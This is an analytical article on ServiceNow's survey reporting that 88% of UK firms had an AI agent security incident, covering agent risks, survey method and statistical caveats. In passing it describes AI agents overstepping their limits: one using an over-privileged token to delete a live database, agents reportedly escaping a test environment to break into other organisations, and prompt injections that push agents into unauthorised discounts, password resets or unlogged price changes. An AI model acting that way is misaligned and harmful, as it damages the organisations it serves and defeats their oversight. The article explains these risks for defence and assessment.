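# ServiceNow's finding that 88% of UK firms had an AI agent security incident

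## What ServiceNow reported and what the terms mean

On 20 October 2026 the American software company ServiceNow announced that nine in ten organisations worldwide had experienced an "agentic AI security incident", meaning a security incident involving an AI agent, in the past year. Its press release, *90% of organizations worldwide already had an agentic AI security incident*, was based on a survey of senior security and technology managers in 20 countries and gave no separate figure for the UK. ITPro published the UK figure three days later in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*. The same study found a similar rate, 92%, in both Germany and India, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026).

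ServiceNow also warned that "ungoverned agentic AI exposure is compounding inside the enterprise", meaning that firms are adding agents faster than they are adding controls over them. ITPro put this more bluntly in its headline, warning that more incidents will come. Ben de Bont, ServiceNow's chief information security officer, pointed to "the agentic incidents making headlines this year", which ITPro linked to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other organisations. ServiceNow did not say how many incidents it expects or when.

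ServiceNow sells cloud software that large organisations use to run IT support, customer service, personnel matters and other internal work. It is on course for nearly $16 billion in subscription revenue in 2026, according to *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It sells AI agents that do some of this work, as well as software for finding, monitoring and stopping agents, including other companies' agents. Its main product for managing agents is AI Control Tower, and in August ServiceNow (2026) announced six security products that plug into it. The October release ends with a pitch for the same range.

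### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions in other systems, such as reading files, sending messages or changing records, with little or no human approval of each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. If an employee forgets a password, an ordinary chatbot explains how to reset it, while an agent resets it for them.

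The IT help desk was the most common use of AI agents, at 56.4%, in the research covered by SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. ServiceNow launched its own help-desk agent in February 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026) describes the demonstration video. In the video, a worker cannot log in to the company's virtual private network, the encrypted connection that staff use from outside the office. The agent traces the fault to the worker's token, a one-time password for the network. It refreshes the token, then checks that the fix has worked. According to Lagonsin's *ServiceNow unveils Autonomous Workforce & EmployeeWorks* (2026), the same agent resets passwords and arranges access to software, and it hands a case to human staff when it reaches its limits or needs approval.

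Even these small jobs require a lot of access. The agent has to read the request, which is free text that any employee can write, and look that employee up in the staff directory. To find the fault, it needs live data about the company's network, which ServiceNow's agent collects from monitoring tools, cybersecurity software and other applications, according to SiliconANGLE. It also needs permission to make changes in the system that issues tokens, resets passwords and grants software access. Anyone who controls that system can get into most of the others. Finally, the agent needs its own credentials, typically a secret key or token that other software accepts as proof of identity.

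A human technician on the same desk has much the same access, but works through one ticket at a time and may well notice an odd request. ServiceNow says its agents keep to role-based permissions, follow the customer's approval rules and leave a full audit trail. Those are the right things to promise, but how well they work depends on the permissions and rules the customer sets.

### How agents come to figure in security incidents

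*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) sets out the risks at length. Cyber security agencies in five countries, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, produced the guidance, and the American co-author, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. A few days later, *Stop asking if you're secure. Start asking if you're in control* (de Bont and Grady, 2026), co-written by ServiceNow's security chief, named three risks: excessive permissions, flawed logic and compromised inputs. Most of the risks arise through six routes.

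Of these, only prompt injection is specific to AI. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The text might be in a help-desk ticket or on a web page. The agencies' example is a phishing email that makes an email-monitoring agent download malware. *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview in which Bhakti Pitre, a ServiceNow vice president, described an agent allowed to give 10% discounts that starts giving 100% discounts after an injection.

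Giving an agent more permissions than its task needs does no damage by itself, but it increases the damage possible when something else goes wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the insider had no authority to delete. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with many privileges to act for them.

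An attacker with stolen credentials can act as the agent without having to manipulate it. The activity then appears in the logs under a trusted name, which delays detection. The agencies point out that theft is easier when a firm never changes its agents' keys or shares one key among several agents. A related problem occurs when a firm retires an agent and forgets to cancel its access. Kroll, a consultancy that sells services in this area, calls such agents "ghost agents" because they have working keys and no owner.

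An agent can also take a harmful action that nobody asked for, even without an attacker. The agencies imagine an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require reboots. ServiceNow's marketing repeatedly cites a real case. According to *The dangers of shadow AI* (Ramzipoor, 2026), on ServiceNow's website, an agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task, looked for a fix, found a token that gave far more access than it should have, and used it to delete its company's entire live database. The whole sequence took nine seconds. Lichtenberg adds that the backups were lost too.

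The platform that runs the agent may have an ordinary software bug, but a single bug can expose every customer running the affected version. In October 2025 the security firm AppOmni found such a flaw in ServiceNow's AI agent and chatbot components, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, as CyberScoop reported. On 30 October ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, and it said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then. It also emailed its customers about the problem, according to CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*.

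An unregistered agent runs in live systems without the security team having any record of it. ServiceNow and others call this shadow AI. This often starts without bad intent. Kroll describes employees with no technical training who build agents in drag-and-drop tools and give them access to sensitive systems without understanding the implications. A survey of data security professionals commissioned by Microsoft found that 29% of employees had used unsanctioned agents for work. An unregistered agent may work well for years, but nobody has reviewed its permissions, is monitoring it or will think to switch it off. The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

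The routes overlap in practice. The nine-second deletion required both a token with too much access and an agent that searched for and found it, so a firm sorting its incidents by cause would have to list this one under both.

### What the word "incident" can cover

ServiceNow's press release does not define "agentic AI security incident." Security teams use "incident" for events of very different severity, which the help-desk agent can illustrate.

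The mildest kind of incident is a policy violation, in which a person or an agent breaks an internal rule about agents but no harm follows. For example, the IT department might connect the help-desk agent to the payroll system without the sign-off that company rules require. A month later, an auditor notices and removes the connection. The agent never opened a payroll record, but the connection still broke the rules, and the company now has a ticket recording the violation.

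A near miss is an unwanted agent action or an attack that a person or safeguard stopped before it did harm. For example, a ticket might contain hidden text telling the agent to reset the finance director's password and send the new one to an outside address. The agent starts to comply, but a rule requiring human approval for directors' accounts stops it. Many people would log this as an incident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise firms to prioritise reviewing "high-risk incidents", which they say include cases where a guardrail triggers or a human reviewer denies an action.

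ServiceNow's own software can open an incident record at the same early point, based only on an alert. At the company's conference in May, its president, Amit Zavery, simulated an attack in which a hidden instruction told an agent to set shipping charges to $1 and keep no record of the change. An alert flagged the injection, and Zavery pressed the kill switch. The software revoked the agent's permissions, traced what the agent had touched and automatically opened a top-priority ("P1") security incident. Lichtenberg, who described the demonstration, mentions no order that went out at the false price.

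In a confirmed harmful event, damage has occurred and the firm has established that an agent was involved. For example, the finance director's password does change, and the attacker spends an afternoon in the director's mailbox. Harm includes lost or exposed data, lost money and systems that stop working. It can occur without an intruder, as in the nine-second deletion. "Confirmed" excludes the many cases in which a log looks suspicious but an investigation finds nothing or nobody investigates.

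Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data breach is reportable if it involves personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. If the director's mailbox held staff salaries and home addresses, the company very probably has to report. If it held only the design of an unreleased product, the loss might cost far more and still fall outside the rule, because no personal data was involved. The law also covers accidental loss and destruction, so an agent that wipes customer records can trigger the duty to report even without an attacker. Kroll argues that when 50 or more agents are involved in a breach, working out what happened to which data within 72 hours becomes nearly impossible.

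One attack can pass through several of these stages in an afternoon, and at any of them a firm could truthfully say it had an incident.

ServiceNow also asked about containment, and ITPro reports that 36% of UK firms can contain an incident in under 24 hours. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or continuing, while detection means noticing it and recovery means repairing the damage. In the mailbox case, detection is spotting a strange login, containment is locking the attacker out and removing the agent's power to reset passwords, and recovery may take weeks.

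Pitre told her interviewers that a kill switch is "not just a button", and Anthony reports that she distinguished between pausing an agent and revoking its access. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause while someone investigates. The agent giving away 100% discounts needs its access revoked, and the firm should know beforehand which business processes will stop when that happens. The choice matters most when someone has stolen a key, because the thief can keep using it until the firm cancels it, even if the agent is paused. Some incidents happen too fast for either response. A firm can contain a slow data leak within 24 hours and save most of its data, but the agent that deleted the database finished before anyone could have stopped it.

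## How the survey was done and what it found

ServiceNow carried out its study, *Deployed but ungoverned: the state of agentic security*, with Phronesis Partners, a commercial research firm. According to a method note at the end of ServiceNow's press release, more than 3,700 security and technology managers in 20 countries took part, all at vice-president level or above. They worked for midsize and large organisations, 97% of which had annual revenue of $250 million or more.

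The title "vice president" doesn't indicate a consistent level of seniority. American banks give it to large numbers of middle managers, while many British companies don't use it at all, so the UK respondents presumably held posts that the researchers treated as equivalent, such as director or head of department. The release's headline calls the respondents "global security leaders", but the method note also includes technology managers and doesn't separate the two groups. A head of security usually sees the incident log, while a head of IT may hear only about the worst cases, or may count any fault that produced a ticket as an incident.

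### How Phronesis Partners finds people to survey

Phronesis Partners has more than 500 analysts and does market research for consultancies, investors, luxury brands and technology companies. In 2020 it set up a network of more than 100,000 executives at large companies to answer its surveys. Its *Why Audit and Professional Services Firms Use Market Research* describes this kind of resource as the firm's "proprietary B2B panel", meaning a pool of managers who answer questions about their work. Elsewhere on its website, the firm offers to recruit hard-to-find people on request, and it uses partner firms to extend its reach. ServiceNow's respondents could have come from any of these sources.

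Business panels are normally opt-in, meaning their members have signed up to answer surveys. In a probability sample, researchers instead draw names at random from a known population, such as every UK company above a certain size, so they can generalise the result with a stated margin of error. ServiceNow does not claim to have used a probability sample. Hardly any surveys of senior managers in 20 countries use one, because no complete list of those managers exists and most would ignore the invitation.

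Relying on volunteers can skew a survey because the topic attracts some people and puts off others. A manager whose company runs hundreds of agents and has just had trouble with one has more reason to join a survey on agent security than a manager whose company has barely started using them. This matters less if the invitation mentioned only "business technology".

Phronesis Partners also has a division for "thought leadership", which is research that a client commissions in order to publish. The company says this work helps clients to "inspire real actions and generate conversations", and it lists reports for Accenture, Capgemini and Boston Consulting Group among its past projects. The client chooses the subject and decides which results go in the press release. The business is respectable, and nothing about it implies that anyone made up answers.

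### Missing details of the method

Neither the press release nor the coverage in ITPro, IT Finanzmagazin, ETV Bharat and NDTV Profit includes the wording of the incident question, a definition of an incident, the UK sample size, the recruitment method or the fieldwork dates.

The wording of the question could change the result a lot. Respondents asked "Has your organisation had a security incident involving an AI agent?" would have to recall one unprompted, and would probably think of something serious. Many more would report an incident if they were given a list of ten kinds of event, from data theft to an agent exceeding its permissions, and told to tick all that apply. Survey companies use both formats.

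Respondents may also have differed over whether an incident had to involve their own firm's agents. ITPro names Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, among the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into. A security manager whose firm had suffered a similar attack by another company's agents could reasonably have answered yes, even if the firm's own agents had caused no problems.

India is the only country with a known sample size, which ETV Bharat puts at 500. That leaves about 3,200 respondents for the other 19 countries, or fewer than 170 each on average. The UK is a large market and may well have had more, but the smaller its sample was, the less precise the 88% figure is.

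The survey dates matter because Anthropic and Meta made similar admissions after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A manager who answered in August, after weeks of these stories, would be more likely than one who answered in May to remember an odd event from the winter and call it an agent incident.

### Results by country

ITPro published the fullest set of UK results. IT Finanzmagazin published the German results, and the Indian results come from a separate national edition of the study that ServiceNow published in November.

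| Share of organisations that... | UK | All 20 countries | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had an agentic security incident in the past year | 88% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| contained it in under 24 hours | 36% | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| run 100 to 999 agents | 51% | 49% | 54% | – |
| run more than 1,000 agents | 38% | 35% | 29% | – |
| have a full record of every agent in live use | 53% | 57% | 59% | – |
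| found unregistered agents | 24% | 29% | – | 37% |
| have a complete map of what their agents can access | about 75% | 76% | – | – |
| can watch their agents in real time | 31% | 19% | – | – |
| cannot act automatically when an agent misbehaves | – | 66% | – | 67% |
| have governance rules covering the main aspects of agent use | 51% | under 50% | 46% | – |
| design security in before building an agent | 48% | 44% | 42% | – |

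*A dash means that neither the press release nor the coverage includes the result.*

The UK and global figures for monitoring agents in real time are probably not comparable. ServiceNow's global figure of 19% is the share of organisations that can see more than 90% of their agents in real time. ITPro gives 31% for the UK without mentioning a threshold. British firms may be better at monitoring agents, ITPro may have left out a condition, or the UK figure may come from a different breakdown of the answers.

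Some Indian results have no published UK equivalent. In India, 51% of organisations have automated real-time detection of odd agent behaviour. According to a Marathi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026), 83% use agents in operational technology, the systems that run machinery and other physical equipment, and only 29% of those have a separate security framework for it. The same report gives the share that cannot act automatically as 97%, which looks like a misprint, since NDTV Profit and the English version both give 67%.

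### The 36% that contained an incident within a day

ServiceNow's release gives 36% as the share of UK organisations with an incident that contained it within a day. ITPro describes the 36% as a share "of those polled", which would mean all UK respondents. The German and Indian reports also base their figures on organisations that had an incident, so the release is the better guide. On that basis, about 32% of all UK respondents (36% of 88%) had an incident and contained it within a day, 56% had one but did not contain it that quickly, and 12% did not report an incident.

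The two versions also differ in what they measure. ITPro writes that respondents "were able to contain an incident", which a firm could claim without having had one. According to the release, the firms did contain one. That version relies on managers' memory of real incidents, which is better evidence than their confidence that they could contain one.

It is also possible that the 36% is a global figure, not a UK one. It matches the global result exactly, and elsewhere ITPro prints a global 13% among the UK numbers without a label. But the sentence before it is about UK firms, so it more naturally reads as a UK figure. India's result is also 36%, so the match with the global result may be a coincidence.

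Even with the right denominator, the measure is vague. A firm with 1,000 agents may have had several incidents in a year, and respondents may have been thinking of the latest, the worst or a typical one. It is also unclear when the 24 hours began. If an agent leaks data for three weeks and the security team stops it an hour after noticing, one manager will answer "under 24 hours" and another "three weeks".

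ServiceNow links slow containment to a lack of automation, noting that two-thirds of organisations need a person to step in when an agent misbehaves. That delay matters when an attack is over in seconds, but it doesn't explain why so many firms took more than 24 hours to contain an incident, because a person can revoke an agent's key in minutes. Those firms more likely noticed late, did not know which keys the agent had, or hesitated to shut down something the business relied on.

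### The 13% with "defensible" programmes

ServiceNow scored organisations on five domains: attack surface (every point where an attacker could try to get in), accountability, security by design, visibility and audit readiness. Only 13% had what it calls a "defensible" programme. IT Finanzmagazin makes clear that this figure is global, and the coverage gives no UK equivalent. ITPro slightly misreports the finding by describing the 13% as firms whose programmes are designed to measure these domains, when ServiceNow did the measuring.

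The release has no scoring rules, but a ServiceNow graphic in IT Finanzmagazin contains a possible clue. It has four figures, which match four of the five domains quite well:

- 20% of organisations have one person accountable for agent security (accountability).
- 21% have a unified view of their agents (visibility).
- 32% have an automated gate that blocks an agent's release until it passes security checks (security by design).
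- 47% can produce a complete package of evidence on demand (audit readiness).

The caption doesn't label these figures as Germany's or as the whole sample's. India's results on the same four points are nearly identical, at 19%, 18%, 30% and 47%.

If these were the tests, and an organisation had to pass all of them, the share passing could not exceed 20%, the lowest of the four figures. If the results were independent of each other, the share would be 0.20 × 0.21 × 0.32 × 0.47, or about 0.6%. To reach 13%, roughly two-thirds of the organisations with a single accountable person would have to pass the other three tests too. That could happen, since a firm that is careful about one thing is often careful about others. A points system with a pass mark could also produce 13%, but the result would depend largely on where the pass mark was set.

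The individual tests are also debatable. A bank that clearly divides responsibility for agents, in writing, between its security chief and its head of operations would fail a test that requires one named person. A firm that closely monitors all its agents through two separate systems would fail a test for a unified view. ServiceNow describes its own platform as "a single pane of glass", so its customers would find the second test easier to pass.

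The release contrasts the 13% with the "many" security leaders who rate their own agent security as established, but gives no figure for that group. In India, half of security leaders gave themselves that rating. Managers probably overrate their own programmes, but by how much depends on a standard that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Whether the answers fit together

A firm can't map what every agent has access to unless it knows about every agent. Yet 76% of organisations claim a complete, current map of every agent's access, and only 57% claim a full record of the agents themselves, so at least 19% claim the map without the record. In the UK, the gap between the two figures is about 22 points. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the 57% also had to have processes for tracking changes, and some firms may have a good list but no process for updating it. The rest looks like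 overconfidence, since it is easy to say yes when asked about a complete map, especially for a senior manager who has never had to use it.

The gap between the map and real-time monitoring is wider but easier to explain. At least 57% of organisations claim a complete map of agent access but cannot see more than 90% of their agents in real time. Both answers can be true, because an access map shows what agents are able to reach, while real-time monitoring shows what they are doing. Kulmeet Bawa, who runs ServiceNow's business in India, made much the same distinction when the Indian results came out.

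A firm has to look for unregistered agents to find them. British organisations were the least likely to have found any, at 24%, but also the least likely to have a full record of their agents, at 53%. At least 23% of UK respondents therefore lacked a full record and had found no unregistered agents. Some of those firms may have none, but others probably haven't searched, so the 24% is better read as a minimum.

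The mere discovery of an unregistered agent can't account for most of the 88%, though some firms may have counted it as an incident. Even if every UK firm that found one did so, at least 64% of respondents must have been reporting something else.

### Why "UK firms" is too broad

The 88% figure describes large organisations that already use agents heavily. Most UK businesses are small and had almost no chance of appearing in the survey. Its $250 million revenue minimum also excludes many companies that most people would consider big local employers. Size affects the result too, because a larger firm has more opportunities for at least one incident.

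In the UK sample, 89% of respondents also work for organisations that run at least 100 agents (the sum of the two bands in the table). ServiceNow does not say whether it screened out organisations with no agents, but hardly any can have been in the UK sample. A firm trying out its first two or three agents can therefore learn very little from the 88% figure about its own chances of an incident.

It is also unclear how the survey defined a UK organisation. The UK group might consist of companies with headquarters in the UK, or of managers who work there. If it was based on where managers work, it would include the London offices of American banks and Japanese manufacturers, whose managers may have answered for the whole company. An incident at a factory in Ohio could then count towards the UK total. The method note also does not rule out counting one incident twice if two managers from the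 same company took part.

A more accurate headline would be that 88% of the senior managers surveyed in the UK, nearly all from large organisations with many AI agents, reported an agent-related security incident. ServiceNow overgeneralises from its global result in the same way when its headline refers to "90% of organizations worldwide".

### ServiceNow's commercial interest

ServiceNow already has a substantial security business, which it has expanded in 2026. At its customer conference in May, ServiceNow (2026) said that in 2025 its security and risk contracts passed $1 billion in annual contract value (the amount customers have agreed to pay per year). That is small compared with the company's total subscription revenue, but ServiceNow described security and risk as one of its fastest-growing sources of demand.

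ServiceNow bought two security companies to speed this up. It completed the Veza deal in March and the Armis deal in April, according to TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'*. Veza's software maps what each person, program and agent has permission to do. Armis's software finds the devices and other assets connected to a company's network. At a press briefing, ServiceNow previewed how Armis's software would also detect AI systems. John Aisien, a senior vice president, told reporters that ServiceNow was now "a security company uniquely built for the agentic era".

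ServiceNow also launched a combined security and risk platform at the May conference, followed on 4 August by a wider range called Autonomous Security. One product in the range, AI Agent Access Security, controls what agents from any supplier can access. Several others were due to go on sale in December, including an AI agent that responds to security incidents. ServiceNow published the survey on 20 October and the Indian edition in November.

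The survey questions closely match ServiceNow's products. Respondents said whether they had a complete, current map of every agent's access. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow strengthens enterprise AI security with Autonomous Security & Risk platform* describes Veza's main product as a continuous, real-time map of every access relationship in a company. AI Control Tower's inventory of agents corresponds to the question about full records, and its kill switch corresponds to the one about stopping an agent that misbehaves. ServiceNow also sells software that produces compliance reports on demand, similar to the "evidence package" that 47% of Indian respondents said they could provide.

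One Indian finding reads almost like an advertisement for integrated security platforms. According to ETV Bharat's Marathi report, the 43% of organisations that manage agent security through such a platform do much better than the rest. Of these, 62% have real-time alerts and 45% automatically act against agents that break policy. If those questions match the ones put to the whole Indian sample, the figures for organisations without a platform would be about 43% and 24%. But integrated platforms usually include alerts and automatic controls, so the finding is close to circular. Firms that buy one probably also spend more on security. It would be more useful to compare how many incidents the two groups had, but the coverage does not include those figures.

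The 88% figure may still be accurate. Companies that sell security software talk to security teams regularly and often know which questions to ask. But ServiceNow gains from a high number and had a say in both the survey's questionnaire and its definition of an incident, which is a reason to want to see both.

### Reasons to take the survey seriously

The survey covered more than 3,700 senior managers, a large sample for this kind of research, so the global figure of 90% is very unlikely to be a fluke caused by a few dozen unusual companies. However, a large sample doesn't correct for a loose definition or a skewed panel.

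The respondents also had some reason to play the problem down. Security chiefs who report an incident, or admit to finding unregistered agents, reveal a weakness in their own programme. An anonymous survey makes such admissions easier, and a manager who wants a bigger budget may be happy to describe a problem. Still, senior people seldom exaggerate their own failures, and the inflated answers in this survey seem to be the flattering ones, such as the claim to have a complete access map.

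The known national results for incidents all fall between 88% and 92%, so a quirk of the British sample or one bad translation is unlikely to explain the UK figure. This agreement is limited evidence, however, because the countries presumably shared a questionnaire and a recruitment method, and a question that was too broad in English would probably be too broad in German as well. Answers to other questions varied more between countries. The share that found unregistered agents ranges from 24% in the UK to 37% in India, and the share running more than 1,000 agents ranges from 29% in Germany to 38% in the UK.

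ServiceNow published some results that do little for its sales pitch. Most organisations say they have a full record of their agents, and three-quarters say they know what those agents can reach. The UK has a larger share of organisations with more than 1,000 agents than Germany but an incident rate four points lower, although ServiceNow argues that scale increases exposure. The gap is too small to count against that argument, but a company inventing numbers to suit itself would have produced results that supported its case more consistently.

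The problem would not be minor even if the 88% figure considerably overstated the number of harmful incidents. If half of the UK respondents who reported an incident were thinking of a policy violation or a near miss, 44% of these large organisations would still have had a harmful event involving an AI agent in a single year. Nobody outside the study can say whether half is too high or too low, because that depends on the question respondents saw.

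## What a count of firms with at least one incident can show

The 88% figure measures prevalence, the share of organisations that had at least one incident in a given period. A firm with one trivial incident counts the same as a firm with fifty serious ones. A firm with thousands of agents also has far more chances of an incident than a firm with three.

### How the number of agents drives the figure

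Suppose that each of a firm's agents has the same chance, p, of being involved in an incident during the year, and that what happens to one agent has no bearing on the others. Each agent then has a 1 − p chance of getting through the year without trouble. For a firm with n agents, the chance that all of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The share of such firms with at least one incident is therefore:

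1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach 88%, p has to be about 2.1% if every firm has 100 agents, 0.42% if every firm has 500 and 0.21% if every firm has 1,000. At 500 agents per firm, that is one incident a year for roughly every 240 agents. Most of ServiceNow's UK respondents work for organisations with at least 100 agents, so a very high figure doesn't require each agent to be especially dangerous. The same risk per agent gives very different results in firms of different sizes:

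| Agents in the firm | Share of firms with at least one incident, if p is 0.42% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 500 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The share of firms with at least one incident is also a poor measure of progress. If firms with 500 agents halved the risk per agent, their average number of incidents would also halve, from about 2.1 a year to 1.1. But that share would fall only from 88% to about 65%.

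The assumption that agents are independent is unrealistic, because agents often share a platform, a model or a key, and one flaw can affect many of them at once. Suppose a firm's 500 agents work in 50 groups of ten, and each group shares a key that exposes all ten agents if it leaks. The firm then has 50 separate chances of an incident instead of 500, and a yearly risk of about 4.2% per group would produce the same 88%. Each agent would also face that 4.2% risk, which is about ten times the risk in the independent case.

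Firms also differ in how careful they are and how much they attract attackers. Biancotti (2017), in *Cyber attacks*, analysed a Bank of Italy survey that asked firms how many cyber attacks had affected them in the past year. About 30% reported at least one. Of these firms, 38% had exactly one and nearly 18% had six or more. If attacks had struck all firms at random, at a rate that produced the same 30%, about 83% of the victims would have had exactly one. The attacks were therefore heavily concentrated on some firms, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

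ServiceNow could test the effect of scale by publishing incident rates for firms with different numbers of agents. For example, if UK firms with fewer than 100 agents had 50 each, those with 100 to 999 had 400, and those with more had 2,000, a yearly risk of about 0.63% per agent would produce the overall rate of 88%. About 27% of firms in the smallest group, 92% in the middle group and nearly all in the largest would have had an incident. If the real rates were equally high in all three groups, the number of agents would explain little, and a broad survey question would be a more likely explanation.

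### What a broad definition does

Survey answers can be wrong in two directions, since some firms that had an incident won't report it and some that had none will. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. They call the share of real cases that a test picks up its sensitivity, and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags its false-positive rate. Applied to firms, the formula is:

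observed share = (true share × sensitivity) + ((1 − true share) × false-positive rate)

If 60% of firms suffered actual harm from an incident involving an agent, and 95% of those firms answered yes, they would account for 57 percentage points of the 88%. The other 31 points would have to come from the 40% of firms that suffered no harm, so about 78% of those firms would also have to answer yes.

Ordinary mistakes could hardly produce so many false positives. Some managers will misremember an incident from 14 months ago as falling within the past year, and others will blame an agent for an unrelated fault. But if one unharmed firm in ten made such a mistake, the headline figure would be only 61%. A question that covers near misses and policy violations could easily produce a figure of 78%, because most firms with hundreds of agents have probably had at least one of those. Managers who reported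 them would be answering correctly, and their answers would be false positives only to readers who assumed that an incident meant harm.

An official survey in Israel gives some idea of how large this effect can be. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses data that the country's statistics bureau collected in 2020 and 2021. The law required selected firms to take part, and 81% did. Of the 993 firms analysed, 46% said they had had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months, counting attempts as well as successful breaches. The rate was above 80% for many large firms that had high revenue and a strong internet presence and operated in a high-risk industry.

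Only about 10% of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm from it. Gandal and colleagues suggest that firms find the costs hard to estimate, so the share harmed may be higher. The survey also covered cyber attacks in general, not AI agent incidents specifically. Still, it wasn't done to sell a product, and it found a rate close to ServiceNow's among large, exposed firms when attempted attacks were included. If the same 10% applied to ServiceNow's UK respondents, about 9% of them would have had a harmful incident.

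Firms in the Italian survey were told to count only attacks that had some effect on their systems or data, however small or brief. On that basis, 35% of firms with 500 or more employees reported an attack. The two countries differ in many ways, but the gap between 35% and more than 80% is about what one would expect when the other survey also counted attempts.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) pointed out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that vague wording also encourages people to report experiences the researchers never meant to cover. In a US government survey of identity theft, one respondent tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property. Respondents to a survey about AI agents could similarly report chatbots that gave wrong information or staff who pasted secrets into ChatGPT.

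### Why the usual margin of error does not apply

The countries other than India have an average of about 168 respondents each. For a random sample of that size, the standard 95% margin of error on a result of 88% is:

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 168) ≈ 0.05

The margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the true UK figure could be anywhere from 83% to 93%. The UK's 88% is therefore not reliably different from the global 90% or Germany's 92%. Separating 88% from 92% reliably would take random samples of about 430 in each country. The containment results are even less precise because they cover only the firms that had an incident, so even the eight-point gap between the UK's 36% and Germany's 28% could be due to chance. The share of firms that found unregistered agents was 24% in the UK and 37% in India, a gap too large to be due to chance.

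A margin of error assumes random sampling. It measures how far a survey's result might differ from the true figure by chance, which researchers can calculate when every firm had a known chance of selection. In an opt-in panel, nobody knows those chances, and some firms had no chance of selection because none of their managers had joined.

A survey can overstate how many firms have had an incident if victims are more likely to respond. In an example from Florêncio and Herley, half of the victims respond but only 10% of non-victims do. If a survey with those response rates invited 1,000 firms, of which 600 had had an incident, 300 firms with an incident and 40 without would respond. The survey would report a rate of 88% instead of the true 60%, even if every respondent told the truth.

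A fivefold difference in response rates is extreme, and nothing published about ServiceNow's survey suggests one. If firms with an incident were twice as likely to respond, the true rate would be about 79% rather than 88%. But this bias can be large in practice. Florêncio and Herley argue that a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner put the share of people who fell for phishing at ten times the estimates from other methods, and they attribute the gap to victims responding more often.

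### Careless and invented answers

Opt-in panels also attract people who want the reward and don't much care about the questions. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), which reports on a survey of 11,114 American adults. Four trap questions asked whether people used a made-up social network called Fizzypress, had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. About 10% claimed to have been to the space station, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four.

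These respondents tend to answer "yes". In Mercer's survey, 7% of people said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. In an earlier Pew study, the equivalent figure was 8% for opt-in samples and between 1% and 2% for panels recruited at random. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) also found, in more than 60,000 interviews, that bogus respondents tended to approve of whatever the question was about. Most also passed the standard checks, and 84% passed an attention check that told them which answer to pick.

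Checking identities doesn't necessarily help. When Mercer kept only the people whose names and addresses matched a voter database, the share who said yes to almost everything rose from 7% to 12%. Many honest people had declined to give their details, while some bogus respondents had supplied details that matched.

But respondents who say yes to everything can't change a figure as high as 88% very much. If they made up 7% of ServiceNow's UK sample, the rate among the rest would still be 87%. If they made up 18%, it would be 85%. The effect on a low figure is much greater. The 24% of UK firms that found unregistered agents would drop to about 18% in the first case and 7% in the second. Surveys can badly overstate rare things in this way. Pew Research Center reports that 12% of under-30s in one opt-in survey said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

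Pew studied the general public, and a panel of executives may be more or less reliable. Recruiters can check a manager's employer and job title, which should keep out some impostors. But Mercer designed the traps partly to catch people who claim whatever will qualify them for a survey, and such people might well claim to be a vice president of security. If ServiceNow's respondents came from a panel, people who don't hold the job would be a bigger worry than people who click too fast, because an impostor's answers would provide no information about any firm.

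### The case against cybercrime surveys

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" could be placed in the cybercrime surveys of their day. They mainly criticized estimates of money lost. In a survey of 1,000 people, a single unverified claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. A count of firms with at least one incident is much less sensitive to exaggeration, because each respondent can add at most one firm to the count.

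False answers can distort survey estimates of rare events. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported cases could be false. This is much less of a problem for an 88% figure, because that proportion of liars would barely change it.

Their rule on disclosure is a stronger objection to ServiceNow's survey. They would give no weight to a survey that doesn't disclose its methodology, because even careful surveys can go badly wrong. ServiceNow hasn't published its question or recruitment method, so its survey would fail that test. Giving the result no weight is too severe, since more than 3,000 managers saying yes is some evidence. But the rule is reasonable for anyone who wants to use the 88% to estimate how many firms suffered harm.

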